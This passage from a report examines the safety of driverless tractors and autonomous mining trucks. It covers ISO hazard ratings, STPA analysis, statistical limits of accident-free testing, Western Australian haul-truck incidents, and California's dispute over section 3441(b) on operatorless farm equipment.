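| 0 | No injury | Under 0.01% | Easy |
| 1 | Light or moderate injury, full recovery | 0.01% to 0.1% | More than 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injury, survival probable | 0.1% to 1% | More than 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injury, survival uncertain | 1% to 10% | People generally can't avoid harm |
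| 4 | (not used) | 10% or more | (not used) |

Exposure can also be rated by frequency, from about once in a lifetime to almost every operation. The three ratings give a required performance level from *a* (least demanding) to *e* (most demanding). Hazards whose risk is low enough need only ordinary quality management.

### Rating a person behind the implement

Suppose a tractor can back up on its own to free a plugged ripper. It stops, and the farmer walks up behind the ripper to see what is wrong. The hazard is that the tractor could reverse while the farmer is there.

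Severity is the easy part. A ripper weighs several tonnes and has long steel shanks, so the rating is S3.

Suppose somebody spends two minutes behind the tool on almost every ten-hour run. Rated by duration, this exposure is E2, because it takes up 0.3% of the operating time. But it happens in almost every operation, which makes it E4 when rated by frequency. ISO 25119 requires the higher rating when both methods are appropriate, so the exposure is rated E4.

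Avoidance depends on who could prevent the injury after the malfunction. There is no driver who might look back and brake, so only the farmer can. If the ripper starts 2 m away and moves at 1 m/s, the farmer has two seconds to notice and get clear, possibly while bending over to pull out stalks. It would be hard to argue that more than 90% of people would manage this, so the rating is C3. The manufacturer can't lower it by adding a warning horn to the control system, because the standard excludes such measures from this rating. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) similarly concludes that removing the driver from a car generally raises this rating to C3.

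All three ratings are the highest available, so the function that keeps the tractor still has to meet level *e*.

The simplest response is to remove the hazard by making the tractor unable to reverse in driverless mode, although somebody may then have to come out and free the ripper. The manufacturer would still have to rate other hazards, such as the tool swinging into somebody during a turn.

If the tractor must reverse, the manufacturer writes a safety goal, such as never moving backward while anyone is within 5 m of the tool. A reasonable design would use two different rear-facing sensors, each with its own processor and its own way to hold the brakes. The processors would check each other, and the tractor would stay still if they disagreed. Engineers would then cut wires, cover lenses and restart processors to confirm that every fault leaves the tractor stopped. They would also test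 with people standing, crouching and lying down behind the tool.

The safety level a machine needs can depend as much on the people near it as on its design. Bell rated a collision between a person and a 1.9-tonne orchard robot under ISO 13849-1, a general machinery standard with a similar scale. During trials the robot needed level *d*, because people nearby would keep their distance and had several ways to escape. In commercial use it needed level *e*, because curious, untrained people might walk up to it. Bell suggested limiting their access, which would lower the required level.

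### What a reliability level leaves out

Under ISO 13849-1, performance level *e* means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Engineers calculate this from the failure rates of the parts, the number of independent channels and the share of faults the system can detect, so they don't have to run the machine for that long.

The calculation counts failures of the control system, but not cases where the camera works perfectly and the software still doesn't recognize a person. Suppose somebody is behind the tool once every ten hours, the software misses one person in a hundred, and the tractor reverses during one in a hundred of those misses. The tractor would then reverse toward an undetected person once every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times as often as level *e* allows for a failure.

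Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft (2016), in *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures*, found the same difficulty with field robots. They read the standards as requiring level *e* for collision avoidance all the way from the sensor to the brakes, which sensing might not be able to reach. They proposed checking separately that the camera works and that its software performs well. They tested two simple camera checks, one for a normal spread of brightness in the picture and one for a white square with a black cross at a known position. Both checks caught a fully covered lens but missed partly covered ones.

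### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Methods that start from broken parts also tend to miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The bulldozer at Wilpinjong, for example, was following its programmed path when it hit the excavator. A fault tree could include such an accident only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research center VTT, explains the method with a driverless work machine as its example. The analysis has four steps:

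1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as a death, and which states of the machine could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls the machine, including the commands each controller gives and the information it receives.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or fail to give a needed one.

For the third step, take the command that holds a tractor still. It can be unsafe in four ways:

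| Problem with the command | Illustrative case |
|---|---|
| Missing | Somebody stands where no camera is pointing |
| Given when it causes harm | The tractor stops abruptly in front of a staffed machine |
| Too late | The software waits for more pictures before braking |
| Ended too soon | Dust clears and the tractor restarts with somebody behind the tool |

The last case can happen without any part failing. The tractor stops because of dust, and the farmer walks over to find out why. The cameras then correctly detect that the dust has gone, and the tractor restarts as designed. Deere's kit also restarts by itself after dust, so its engineers would need to examine this case. A safer rule might be for the tractor to check the area behind the tool once the view clears, sound the horn and wait several seconds before moving.

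Car engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. According to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, the standard suggests STPA as a suitable method.

STPA doesn't estimate how often an accident will happen, and it still depends on what the team can imagine. Baumgart, who works for Volvo's autonomous machine business, and Punnekkat write in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that it suits a single, unchanging system and can miss behavior that emerges when several machines interact. This limitation is serious for a mine, but less so for one tractor alone in a field.

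### When two companies make the tractor and the implement

The hazard behind the ripper is harder to assess if different companies made the tractor and the ripper. The tractor's manufacturer controls the brakes, but the ripper's manufacturer knows how far the ripper extends, how it swings and where a camera could see past it. If the camera on the ripper fails to detect the farmer, each company could reasonably say that its product met its specification.

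A driver in the cab can watch the implement and stop the tractor when necessary. Without a driver, the tractor and implement must exchange electronic messages instead. A shared system called Tractor Implement Management already lets an implement send a tractor commands, such as to slow down. For driverless work, the companies also have to agree on what happens if a message arrives late or not at all, and on who tests the two machines together.

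The problem is older than driverless tractors. A study that MTT Agrifood Research Finland began in 2009 examined a seed drill that could communicate with a tractor in this way, and traced a safety problem to the lack of definitions for the whole system. ISO 25119 now includes a method for joining control systems from different sources, but the method covers only malfunctions. An annex to the European edition of ISO 18497 compares Part 1 of the standard with the safety requirements of EU law and marks "risks related to combined machinery" as not covered.

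Three industry groups are working on parts of the problem, as Happich and colleagues describe:

- The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) started a project team in April 2024. It is designing a common architecture so that driverless systems from different companies can work together.
- CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, has a project on the safety of autonomous functions.
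- VDMA, the German machinery association, has a group that develops tests for sensors, mainly for detecting people. It wants to turn them into at least an ISO technical specification.

The VDMA group grew out of a workshop in early 2024, before the 2024 edition of ISO 18497 came out. The workshop concluded that the tests then in the standard were not enough to bring driverless farm machines safely to market. Happich and colleagues still call for a "responsibility map" to settle who is liable for what.

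Deere avoids much of this by limiting its kit to Deere implements. The restriction helps Deere sell implements, but it also has a real safety purpose, because one company can then test the whole combination.

### Which tractor deaths an empty cab would prevent

To show that a driverless tractor is at least as safe as one with a driver, a manufacturer needs to know how often ordinary tractors kill people. The best-known official figure comes from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research agency, which attributed more than 90 worker deaths a year to tractor overturns between 1992 and 2009. Run-overs and road collisions account for many of the other deaths. The California tractor maker Monarch gave its own figure when it asked the state to change its rules in 2021, saying that tractor accidents cause about a third of all farm deaths.

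An empty cab affects each kind of death differently:

| Accident | Would removing the driver prevent the death? |
|---|---|
| Overturn | Nearly always, because the victim is usually the driver |
| Run-over of a driver or passenger who has fallen off | Yes, if nobody rides on the machine |
| Run-over of somebody on the ground | Only if the machine detects people better than a driver would |
| Road collision | No, because a person still drives the tractor on public roads |

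Taking the driver out of a tractor prevents fewer deaths from overturns than one might expect. A protective frame or cab, used with a seat belt, prevents most of these deaths, but many older tractors have neither a frame nor a cab. NIOSH found that only 59% of US farm tractors had rollover protection in 2006. Deere's autonomy kit fits large, recent tractors with cabs, whose drivers were already fairly well protected. Putting a frame on an old tractor would probably save more lives per dollar than making a new one driverless.

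The comparison therefore depends on whose safety is considered, because a driverless tractor could cause fewer deaths overall while being more dangerous to people on the ground.

### How many accident-free hours would be enough

If accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of having none in *n* hours is

*P = e^(−rn)*

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

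Monarch proposed a two-stage test, according to Kernazitskas (2022) in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*. A tractor's technology would first run for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard, then for another 500 hours without one, including work in all four seasons. It would pass each stage only if there were no accidents, injuries or close calls.

For the 500 driverless hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% per hour, so the test could not rule out an accident or close call every 167 hours, or about every 17 working days. If one event in a hundred injured somebody, the limit would still allow an injury every 16,700 hours. The test can reveal that a machine is unsafe, but it can't show that a machine is as safe as a human driver. The same is true of Deere's first pilot season with its second-generation tractors. Even if nobody was hurt in its roughly 3,700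 hours, the upper limit would be about one injury every 1,200 hours.

Showing parity takes far longer. The estimate below uses round numbers chosen for illustration, not official counts. It assumes that US farms have 4 million tractors and use each for 250 hours a year, a total of one billion hours. It also assumes 150 tractor deaths a year, roughly 90 from overturns and 60 from run-overs, collisions and other causes. It counts 20 of those killed as bystanders in fields and assumes that another 400 bystanders were seriously injured.

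| Outcome to compare | Assumed rate with human drivers | Event-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 tractors working 500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death | 1 in 6.7 million hours | 20 million | 40 years |
| Death of a bystander | 1 in 50 million hours | 150 million | 300 years |
| Serious injury to a bystander | 1 in 2.5 million hours | 7.5 million | 15 years |

Halving the assumed tractor hours would double the human rates and halve the test hours needed, but the test for bystander deaths would still take 150 years. One bystander death during the test would lengthen it by more than half, because the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7.

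The calculation also makes four assumptions about the test itself:

- The driverless tractors do the same work in similar fields, near as many people. In practice they start with the easiest jobs, so a good record may partly reflect empty fields.
- The accident rate stays constant. A software update can change how well the tractor detects people, so hours from before the update count for less.
- Accidents are independent. A bad update sent to 1,000 tractors on the same night would break this assumption.
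- Somebody reports every accident.

Even under these assumptions, a tractor exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing. One with a tenth of the human accident rate would pass about 74% of the time.

Manufacturers can learn more quickly by counting encounters with people rather than hours of operation. If a tractor stopped correctly in 3,000 varied, staged encounters, testers could use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that it would fail in no more than about one in 1,000 such encounters. A test team could do this in weeks. Encounters in ordinary work are harder to use because a tractor's log can't include the people it missed. Monarch gave California officials data showing that its tractors detected workers thousands of times a month, but finding any missed workers would require checking recordings or using a second sensor.

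### The farm accident record

No public reporting system records both the injuries caused by driverless farm machines and the hours the machines have worked, so nobody can calculate their accident rate.

The existing injury statistics are of limited use, and the absence of driverless tractors from them would be little evidence that the machines are safe. Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that the US system for classifying workplace injuries has only recently changed to identify farm robots and autonomous machines. The main US survey of workplace injuries also leaves out farms with ten or fewer employees, and the official count of workplace deaths wouldn't include a neighbor killed while walking a dog.

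Shutske calls injury-free hours only a start. Manufacturers should also record what their machines encountered, how the safety functions responded, and the conditions during successful stops and close calls. Companies could then pool anonymous data by task and type of sensor, such as from all tractors that use lidar during tillage. This would give engineers much more data, although a company might hesitate to share records of close calls that could later be used in a lawsuit.

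## What the accident record of driverless mining trucks shows

Mining has a longer and better accident record than farming, although most of it comes from one Australian state. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) looked worldwide for accidents with automated mining equipment in their NIOSH-funded paper, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, and found detailed descriptions only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 incidents at US mines from 2010 to 2020. Seventy-six seemed to involve automation, but on closer reading none involved an automated mining machine. One of the 76, for example, involved an automatic ventilation door that swung back and hit a worker on the cheek after a colleague let go of its control box.

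### How mines keep vehicles apart

Before driverless trucks can run, staff survey the mine and build a digital model of it, with lanes along the haul roads and boundaries around the areas where trucks load and dump. The control system gives each truck a job, such as collecting a load from a particular excavator, and reserves the stretch of lane ahead of the truck. Other driverless trucks can't use that stretch until the system releases it. The reserved stretch appears on a map of the mine as a line in front of the truck, called the permission line.

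Every staffed vehicle in the area must carry a site awareness system or travel with an escort that has one. The equipment broadcasts the vehicle's position and shows its driver a map of nearby trucks and their permission lines. The control system draws a safety zone, or bubble, around the vehicle, and a truck brakes if the bubble touches its path.

Before an inspection, for instance, crews can close an area to trucks by pressing a button in a light vehicle. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, studied a mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine in Western Australia. Trucks there drove into areas that crews thought they had closed, because somebody had forgotten to press the button or hadn't pressed it properly.

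Lidar and radar on the truck are the last layer of protection. They have to detect anything that isn't in the model, but at Jimblebar the software couldn't distinguish tumbleweeds from vehicles. Trucks braked suddenly for both, which made some slide out of their lanes. Detection to the side was limited, and mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that detection was not effective in reverse.

All this depends on people keeping the model up to date. If nobody surveys a new heap of dirt, a truck may try to back into it. The lidar stops the truck at first, but a technician who sees nothing on the map may dismiss the obstacle warning, and the truck then reverses over the heap. Lanes around an excavator also move as it works. At Jimblebar they could switch from one side to the other, and a truck would then arrive behind a bulldozer driver who hadn't been watching the screen.

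### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

The state's regulator publishes short summaries of incidents reported by mines. For January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 that involved automated machines, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs. They mention no deaths. The summaries are a small selection, since Jimblebar alone logged 432 incidents with driverless trucks over five financial years. Most of those were presumably too minor to report.

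In 18 of the 53 truck incidents, a staffed vehicle crossed a driverless truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision.

The drivers in these cases often had a working map on screen. In 2016 a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen and decided there was room to turn. The truck braked when it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided. In 2019 a lighting tower blocked another water cart driver's view. The driver checked the map, misread the truck's position and stopped three meters from it. A third driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when its headlights turned toward him. A fourth driver had to look away from the road to read a screen between the front seats, and stopped about four meters from a truck.

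Moving the screen into the driver's line of sight would be a cheap improvement, but it wouldn't have helped the driver who saw the truck and misjudged the gap.

Underground mines mostly avoid this problem by keeping everyone out of the areas where driverless loaders work. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders and think the separation is part of the reason. Surface mines can't easily do the same, because graders, water carts and bulldozers have to maintain the roads the trucks use. Many newer projects also put staffed and driverless haul trucks on the same roads, which earlier projects usually avoided.

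Ten of the incidents began when a truck lost traction on a road wet from rain or a water cart. In July 2017 an empty truck was going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels slipped. It slowed to 9 km/h, then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered emergency braking, and the truck slid into the roadside bank. Engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that braking hard during a slide was the best response.

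Two slides ended in collisions between driverless trucks. In one, at Jimblebar in March 2019 at around 11 p.m., an empty truck traveling at about 14 km/h collided with a loaded one traveling at 27 km/h. According to Mining Monthly's *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash*, BHP received a formal notice to make improvements.

A driverless truck starts to respond to a wet road only when its wheels slip, unless somebody has set a lower speed limit for that stretch, whereas a human driver can see that the road is wet, slow down and warn the others by radio. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say it isn't known whether driverless trucks slide more often than staffed ones. The Jimblebar data suggest that they do. Bad road conditions contributed to 116 incidents with driverless trucks and 32 with staffed ones, and the rate per hour driven was about four times as high for the driverless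 trucks. Some of that difference may come from better logging.

Some of the summaries describe accidents that support the case for automation. In 2018 a driverless truck slid from wet ground onto dry, turned sideways and rolled over onto its cab. Earlier that year, lightning struck another truck and made a tire explode, which damaged the cab. Either accident could have badly hurt a driver.

### The turn that existed only in the control system

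The best-documented collision with a staffed vehicle happened at Jimblebar during a night shift on August 16, 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket. The control system included the intersection and the loop, but nobody had put up a sign or marked the turn at the site, or told the drivers of staffed vehicles that trucks would be using it.

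A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a working site awareness screen but didn't realize the truck was about to turn across the road. When he saw where it was going, he tried to steer away. The truck detected the cart in its path but was moving at about 40 km/h, too fast to stop in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the cart's driver with minor injuries.

With the braking figures assumed earlier for a haul truck, the truck would have needed about 42 m to stop, and the cart was moving toward it. Better sensors might have made the crash less severe, but the other driver couldn't have known the truck's assigned route from looking at the road.

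The regulator blamed inadequate procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. A more reliable safeguard would be software that keeps a new lane closed until someone on site confirms that the signs are up. According to Pascoe and colleagues, mines in the state got an improved control system after this collision. It now predicts where staffed vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow down earlier.

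A similar error affected a drill rig in 2018. Somebody entered the wrong boundary when updating the map, and the driverless rig crossed a line of cones into an area where a staffed rig was working. Workers noticed and called the control room, which stopped the driverless rig about 15 m from the staffed one.

### Two trucks that moved as workers boarded them

In December 2019, two driverless trucks at another Western Australian mine drove off as workers were about to climb aboard. Nobody was hurt. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the department that then regulated the state's mines, explains how it happened:

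1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped.
2. Staff assumed that the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't restart. They sent two operators to drive them away by hand.
3. In fact both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because light vehicles nearby had lost their connections, and the control system was holding the trucks away from those vehicles' safety bubbles.
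4. Staff began removing the disconnected vehicles from the system, believing that this was safe.
5. When they removed the last one, its bubble disappeared. Nothing was holding the trucks any longer, so they returned to their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and moved forward.

One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

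The trailer had failed, but the trucks responded by stopping safely. No part of either truck failed, and the control system worked as its designers intended throughout. For dangers like this, Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis.

Much of the confusion came from the trucks' modes. Both were in "exception" mode, in which a truck is stopped but may start again by itself. The operators needed them in "suspended" mode to board safely. Lights on each truck showed its mode, but the operators didn't notice them. The regulator thought earlier communication faults might have made people less wary.

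The regulator told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make them easy to recognize, improve training, and assess the risks of letting staff override safety controls. It also suggested moving stopped trucks by remote control, which would probably help most because nobody would have to walk up to them. Making a stopped truck discard its old command would also help, and might have prevented the Christmas Creek collision too, but it would give controllers more work.

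Other accidents have happened while people were recovering a stopped machine. In October 2018, a worker started a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it manually into the path of a passing one. The first truck's site awareness system was still starting up, so the second truck did not have its position. Recovering a stopped train carries a similar risk. In May 2024, five workers repairing a broken-down locomotive for Rio Tinto received an emergency call to get away because an automated ore train was about to hit the back of the broken-down train, according to Mining Review's *Rescuers narrowly escaped autonomous accident says industry*.

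When a driverless truck stops, somebody may need to approach it on foot or by car while people are unsure what it will do next. In a staffed truck, the driver is already in the cab. Automation therefore removes the dangerous job of driving the truck but adds the dangerous, though much less frequent, job of approaching it.

### How driverless trucks compare with staffed ones

The most widely quoted comparison comes from Jimblebar. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that haul truck incidents there fell from 590 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018, while the mine switched from staffed to driverless trucks. In conference slides, McNinch cites the drop as evidence that automation can greatly improve safety.

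The full data are much less convincing. The two figures cover staffed and driverless trucks together. Between those years the rate rose to 858, then fell to 724 and 540, so nearly all the improvement came in the last year. Pascoe and colleagues also give an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole period, which is higher than the rate in any year. That is only possible if they counted either the hours or the incidents in two different ways, so the 91% fall is not reliable.

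Their direct comparison of the two kinds of truck is more useful. The hours in the table were calculated from their incident counts and overall rates, and the other rates were calculated from those hours.

| Jimblebar, financial years 2014 to 2018 | Staffed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven | about 585,000 | about 499,000 |
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| All incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
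| Contact with another machine, per million hours | 231 | 66 |
| Listed injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Listed injuries per million hours | 233 | 6 |

The overall incident rate is only 11% lower for driverless trucks than for staffed ones, but it includes trivial events as well as serious ones. In 190 of the 432 driverless incidents, a truck left its lane. Software can record every such case, while a driver who drifts half a meter over the line probably doesn't report it. Without lane departures and slides, the rate for driverless trucks is about half that for staffed trucks.

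Injuries fell by far the most. Many of the 136 were to the back, neck or shoulders of drivers who sat for long periods, both on rough roads and while excavators dropped heavy loads into the truck. An empty cab prevents these injuries no matter how well the truck drives, so this benefit is close to certain. Of the three people injured with driverless trucks, one was lifting a fuel hose, one was testing a truck and one touched a spinning lidar. The three don't include the water cart driver hurt in a 2014 collision at the same mine in the same period, probably because the study gives each incident only one type and counted his as a collision.

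Contact with other machines fell by about 71%. Similarly, BHP's iron ore chief, Brandon Craig, said in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's mines without driverless trucks (quoted in AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*). The first figure compares one mine over time and the second compares different mines, so their agreement makes a large reduction more believable. Both rely on BHP's own records, which may miss some collisions because a driverless truck has nobody in it to report being bumped by an excavator.

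The accident record also depends on how a company files incidents. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, they couldn't find some that they knew about. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as financial losses. When a truck has no driver to hurt, a crash can seem like only a repair expense. A company that counted only incidents filed under safety would therefore make its driverless trucks look safer than they were.

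The gap is even bigger at Rio Tinto, which reported 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at sites with driverless haulage and 2.76 at its other sites. Most of the driverless sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ from the rest in other ways. Roads, weather, training and habits of reporting near misses could all vary between countries.

Rio Tinto must also define a near miss very narrowly. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks detected a possible collision with another machine about 270 times per million hours, roughly 1,000 times Rio Tinto's rate. Rio Tinto's rate can also change a lot by chance because it is based on so few events. If 300 driverless trucks each ran 6,000 hours a year, a rate of 0.27 per million hours would mean about one near miss every two years.

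Craig reported that events that could have killed someone fell by 65% across BHP's Western Australian iron ore mines between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. He gave part of the credit to automation, but BHP was also running other safety programs, including fitting staffed vehicles with collision-prevention equipment, and the published total doesn't separate the effects.

None of these comparisons measures the risk to people who still work near the trucks, because every rate is based on truck hours. A grader driver's risk would be better measured by collisions per hour the driver spends on the haul road. Driverless trucks very probably hurt fewer people overall and hit other machines less often. It is less certain that a grader driver is safer around them, especially since machines cleaning up around excavators were involved in 66 of Jimblebar's 432 driverless incidents.

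### Escondida and the record since 2021

The Western Australian summaries in the review stop in May 2021. The world's fleet of driverless trucks has grown so much that it has almost certainly run most of its hours since then.

One of the newer fleets is at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, which BHP runs. In July 2025, BHP said it had finished a five-year program that made 33 trucks and eight drills driverless in one part of the mine. Less than a month later, the workers' union warned that the trucks were a huge safety risk. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report both sides in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*.

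The union said that a driverless truck hit a shovel on August 25 and that another had overturned the week before. It reported no injuries. BHP confirmed two incidents but said that one of them, by elimination the overturned truck, had happened in March. Both accounts could be right if two trucks overturned, but it seems more likely that one side had the date wrong. If BHP's date is correct, the truck overturned before the company announced that the program was complete.

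BHP also said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit, and that nobody was exposed when the truck hit the shovel. The union's leader, Patricio Tapia, replied that workers still maintain roads and do other jobs in the area. The Western Australian collisions support his point, because they involved this kind of work. BHP had automated the trucks and drills, but a mining shovel normally has an operator in its cab. The company, which was still investigating at the time, may have meant that the operator was in no danger or that the cab was empty. The union has often criticized BHP and has gone on strike during contract talks, so it had a reason to stress the danger, and BHP had a reason to play it down.

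Deaths would be the clearest measure of safety, but the usual statistics don't suit driverless trucks. WorkSafe WA (2025) gives work-related deaths in mining per million hours that people worked. Taking drivers out of trucks reduces those hours, so the rate can stay the same even if fewer people die.

A rate per truck hour would be better, and mines could produce a meaningful one much sooner than farms. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Assuming the state had 800 haul trucks in that period and each ran 5,000 hours a year, there was one fatal accident about every 10 million hours. By the rule of three, driverless trucks would need to run about 31 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than trucks with drivers. At the same yearly hours, the 706 driverless trucks that Australia had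 in 2022 would reach that total in about nine years, and the fleet has grown since. Australia's driverless trucks may therefore have run long enough already, but somebody would have to publish their total hours and confirm every death.

None of the comparisons above includes China, which has the largest fleet. Vehicles from the supplier CiDi alone work at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (Nordqvist, 2026).

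## Getting permission to run driverless machines near workers

In most of the United States, a farmer needs no permit to run a driverless tractor on private land. California is the main exception, because a workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires a person at the controls. Two state bodies have argued over this rule. Cal/OSHA inspects workplaces and enforces the safety rules, which the seven-member Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board writes.

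### What section 3441(b) requires

Section 3441(b) of Title 8 of the state's regulations, which Kernazitskas reproduces in full, requires self-propelled farm equipment to have "an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. The operator may ride somewhere other than the usual seat if the controls there are within easy reach.

One exception lets the operator walk beside the machine. It covers only equipment steered by a furrow, a groove in the soil that holds the wheels on course. The operator must have a good view of the path and any employees nearby, and must stay within 10 feet of the controls with nothing to climb over. A farmer supervising by phone from town therefore can't use the exception. The machine may go no faster than 2 mph, a speed at which it rolls about six feet if the operator takes two seconds to reach the brake.

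Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service, traces the state's rule to driverless tomato harvesters, which followed furrows and had no sensors.

### Two petitions and one trial

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to let operators leave automated machines, provided the machines were used according to the manufacturer's instructions. In effect, each manufacturer would have written its own safety conditions. The board denied the petition in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA reported that there was very little data on the machines' safety (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, 2019).

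In August 2021, Cal/OSHA gave the tractor maker Monarch an experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule during a trial. The variance was for up to five years, and the trial took place at two vineyards, Wente and Crocker & Starr, according to The Robot Report. Monarch's tractor gave a warning when it detected an employee 16 to 33 feet away, slowed at 7 to 16 feet and stopped if anyone came within 7 feet.

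Seven feet is barely enough for a tractor moving at 2 mph to stop before it reaches a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s. With the half-second delay and braking assumed earlier, the two would together cover about 6.8 feet before the tractor stopped. At any higher speed, the tractor would have to start braking sooner, so the slowing zone matters more than the stopping zone.

In December 2021, before the trial had finished, Monarch petitioned for a permanent exception on similar terms. Kernazitskas, an engineer on the board's staff, recommended an advisory committee, partly because the rule doesn't specify whether somebody with a laptop or phone is "at the controls". Cal/OSHA thought the rule was clear and wanted to see the trial results first. In June 2022 the board sided with Cal/OSHA by four votes to three, Precision Farming Dealer reported.

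The trial never settled the question. Two board members with union ties criticized Monarch for leaving unions out of it. In 2024, board member Dave Harrison said the trial's data had turned out to be inaccurate and that getting access to the work sites had been a problem. He gave no details. Monarch has since failed as a business, and the five years ran out in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended them.

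### Cal/OSHA withdraws its opposition

On August 30, 2024, Cal/OSHA sent the board a memo that dropped its opposition to driverless farm vehicles, with two important limits.

For driverless machines that work among people, Cal/OSHA proposed starting with those that weigh under 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and go no faster than 2 mph. Eric Berg, its deputy chief, said at the board's November meeting that such machines would produce a lot of data because they would work close to people, and would be much less likely to kill anyone. A 500-pound machine moving at 2 mph has about as much kinetic energy as an adult walking briskly.

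Hardly any of the machines farmers want to use are that small. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* said the conditions would likely be impossible to meet. AEM's Nick Tindall said that probably none of the machines board members had seen on a tour that October would qualify.

The second limit was about place. According to Hampton (2025) in *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, a field with no employees in it isn't a worksite under Cal/OSHA's authority, so a driverless machine may run there. Agri-Pulse describes the condition slightly differently, as no workers "in the zone of danger". The difference matters to GUSS, a Californian company whose driverless sprayers work in orchards, because the person supervising them is at work but well away from the machines. That person watches up to eight sprayers from a pickup at the edge of the field.

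On this reading, driverless tillage in an empty field should already be legal in California. Yet Deere left the state out when it opened orders for its kit, and in early 2025 one of its managers, Sean Sundberg, was still talking about bringing the product there after the regulation changed. Deere may have been cautious. Another possible reason is that its tractor needs a person in the field at the start and after some stops, and on a large Californian farm that person is usually an employee.

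### The growers' case

The growers' best example is spraying. The driver of an ordinary orchard sprayer sits for hours in the dark with chemicals drifting around the cab. The driver is usually the only person there, so a driverless sprayer would usually expose nobody. Berg and the board's chair, Joe Alioto, agreed at the meeting that driverless pesticide application was a good idea for this reason. Driverless machines would also prevent drivers' deaths in overturns, although a protective frame and a seat belt already prevent most of them.

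Growers also object to the safety standard the state applies to driverless machines. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau wants them judged against today's tractors, which do hurt people, rather than against perfection. Kevin Bland, who spoke at the meeting for two contractors' associations, said that his last three fatality cases all involved people struck by equipment with a driver in it. Three cases chosen by an advocate prove little, but they do show that having a driver doesn't always prevent a machine from hitting someone.

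Little adds that the rule applies only to agriculture, so it bars a driverless mower from working in a vineyard with a crew in the next row but not from cutting the grass in a park where children play. This is a good argument that the rule is inconsistent, but it could equally be an argument for regulating driverless mowers in parks.

AEM weakened the industry's case by overstating it. Tindall told the board that driverless trucks had covered more than 90 million miles in mining with "not a single reported incident". Harrison asked how that could be true. The Jimblebar mine logged 432 incidents, so the claim was false.

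### The worker organizations' case

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's transcript of that meeting, held on November 21, 2024, records what worker organizations want. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which represents farmworkers, made the most detailed argument. Crews often work fast, on uneven ground, close to machinery or on it. Dust and mud can cover a sensor, a branch can break one, and remote supervision needs a cell signal that many fields don't have. The Midwest, where most of the driverless tractors run, has far less of this hand labor, so a good safety record there would be little evidence that the machines are safe in a lettuce field in Salinas.

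The strongest point on either side is that Deere's tillage tractors have been safe, as far as anyone knows, but mainly in fields with nobody in them, which barely test their ability to detect people.

Katten also warned that a machine that sets the pace can make people work faster, as she said had happened in warehouses. Berg had the same worry and named heat illness and strain injuries as the likely results. This concern is partly why Cal/OSHA chose such a low speed limit. Obstacle detectors don't address this risk, so a rule about pace would have to cover how employers use the machines.

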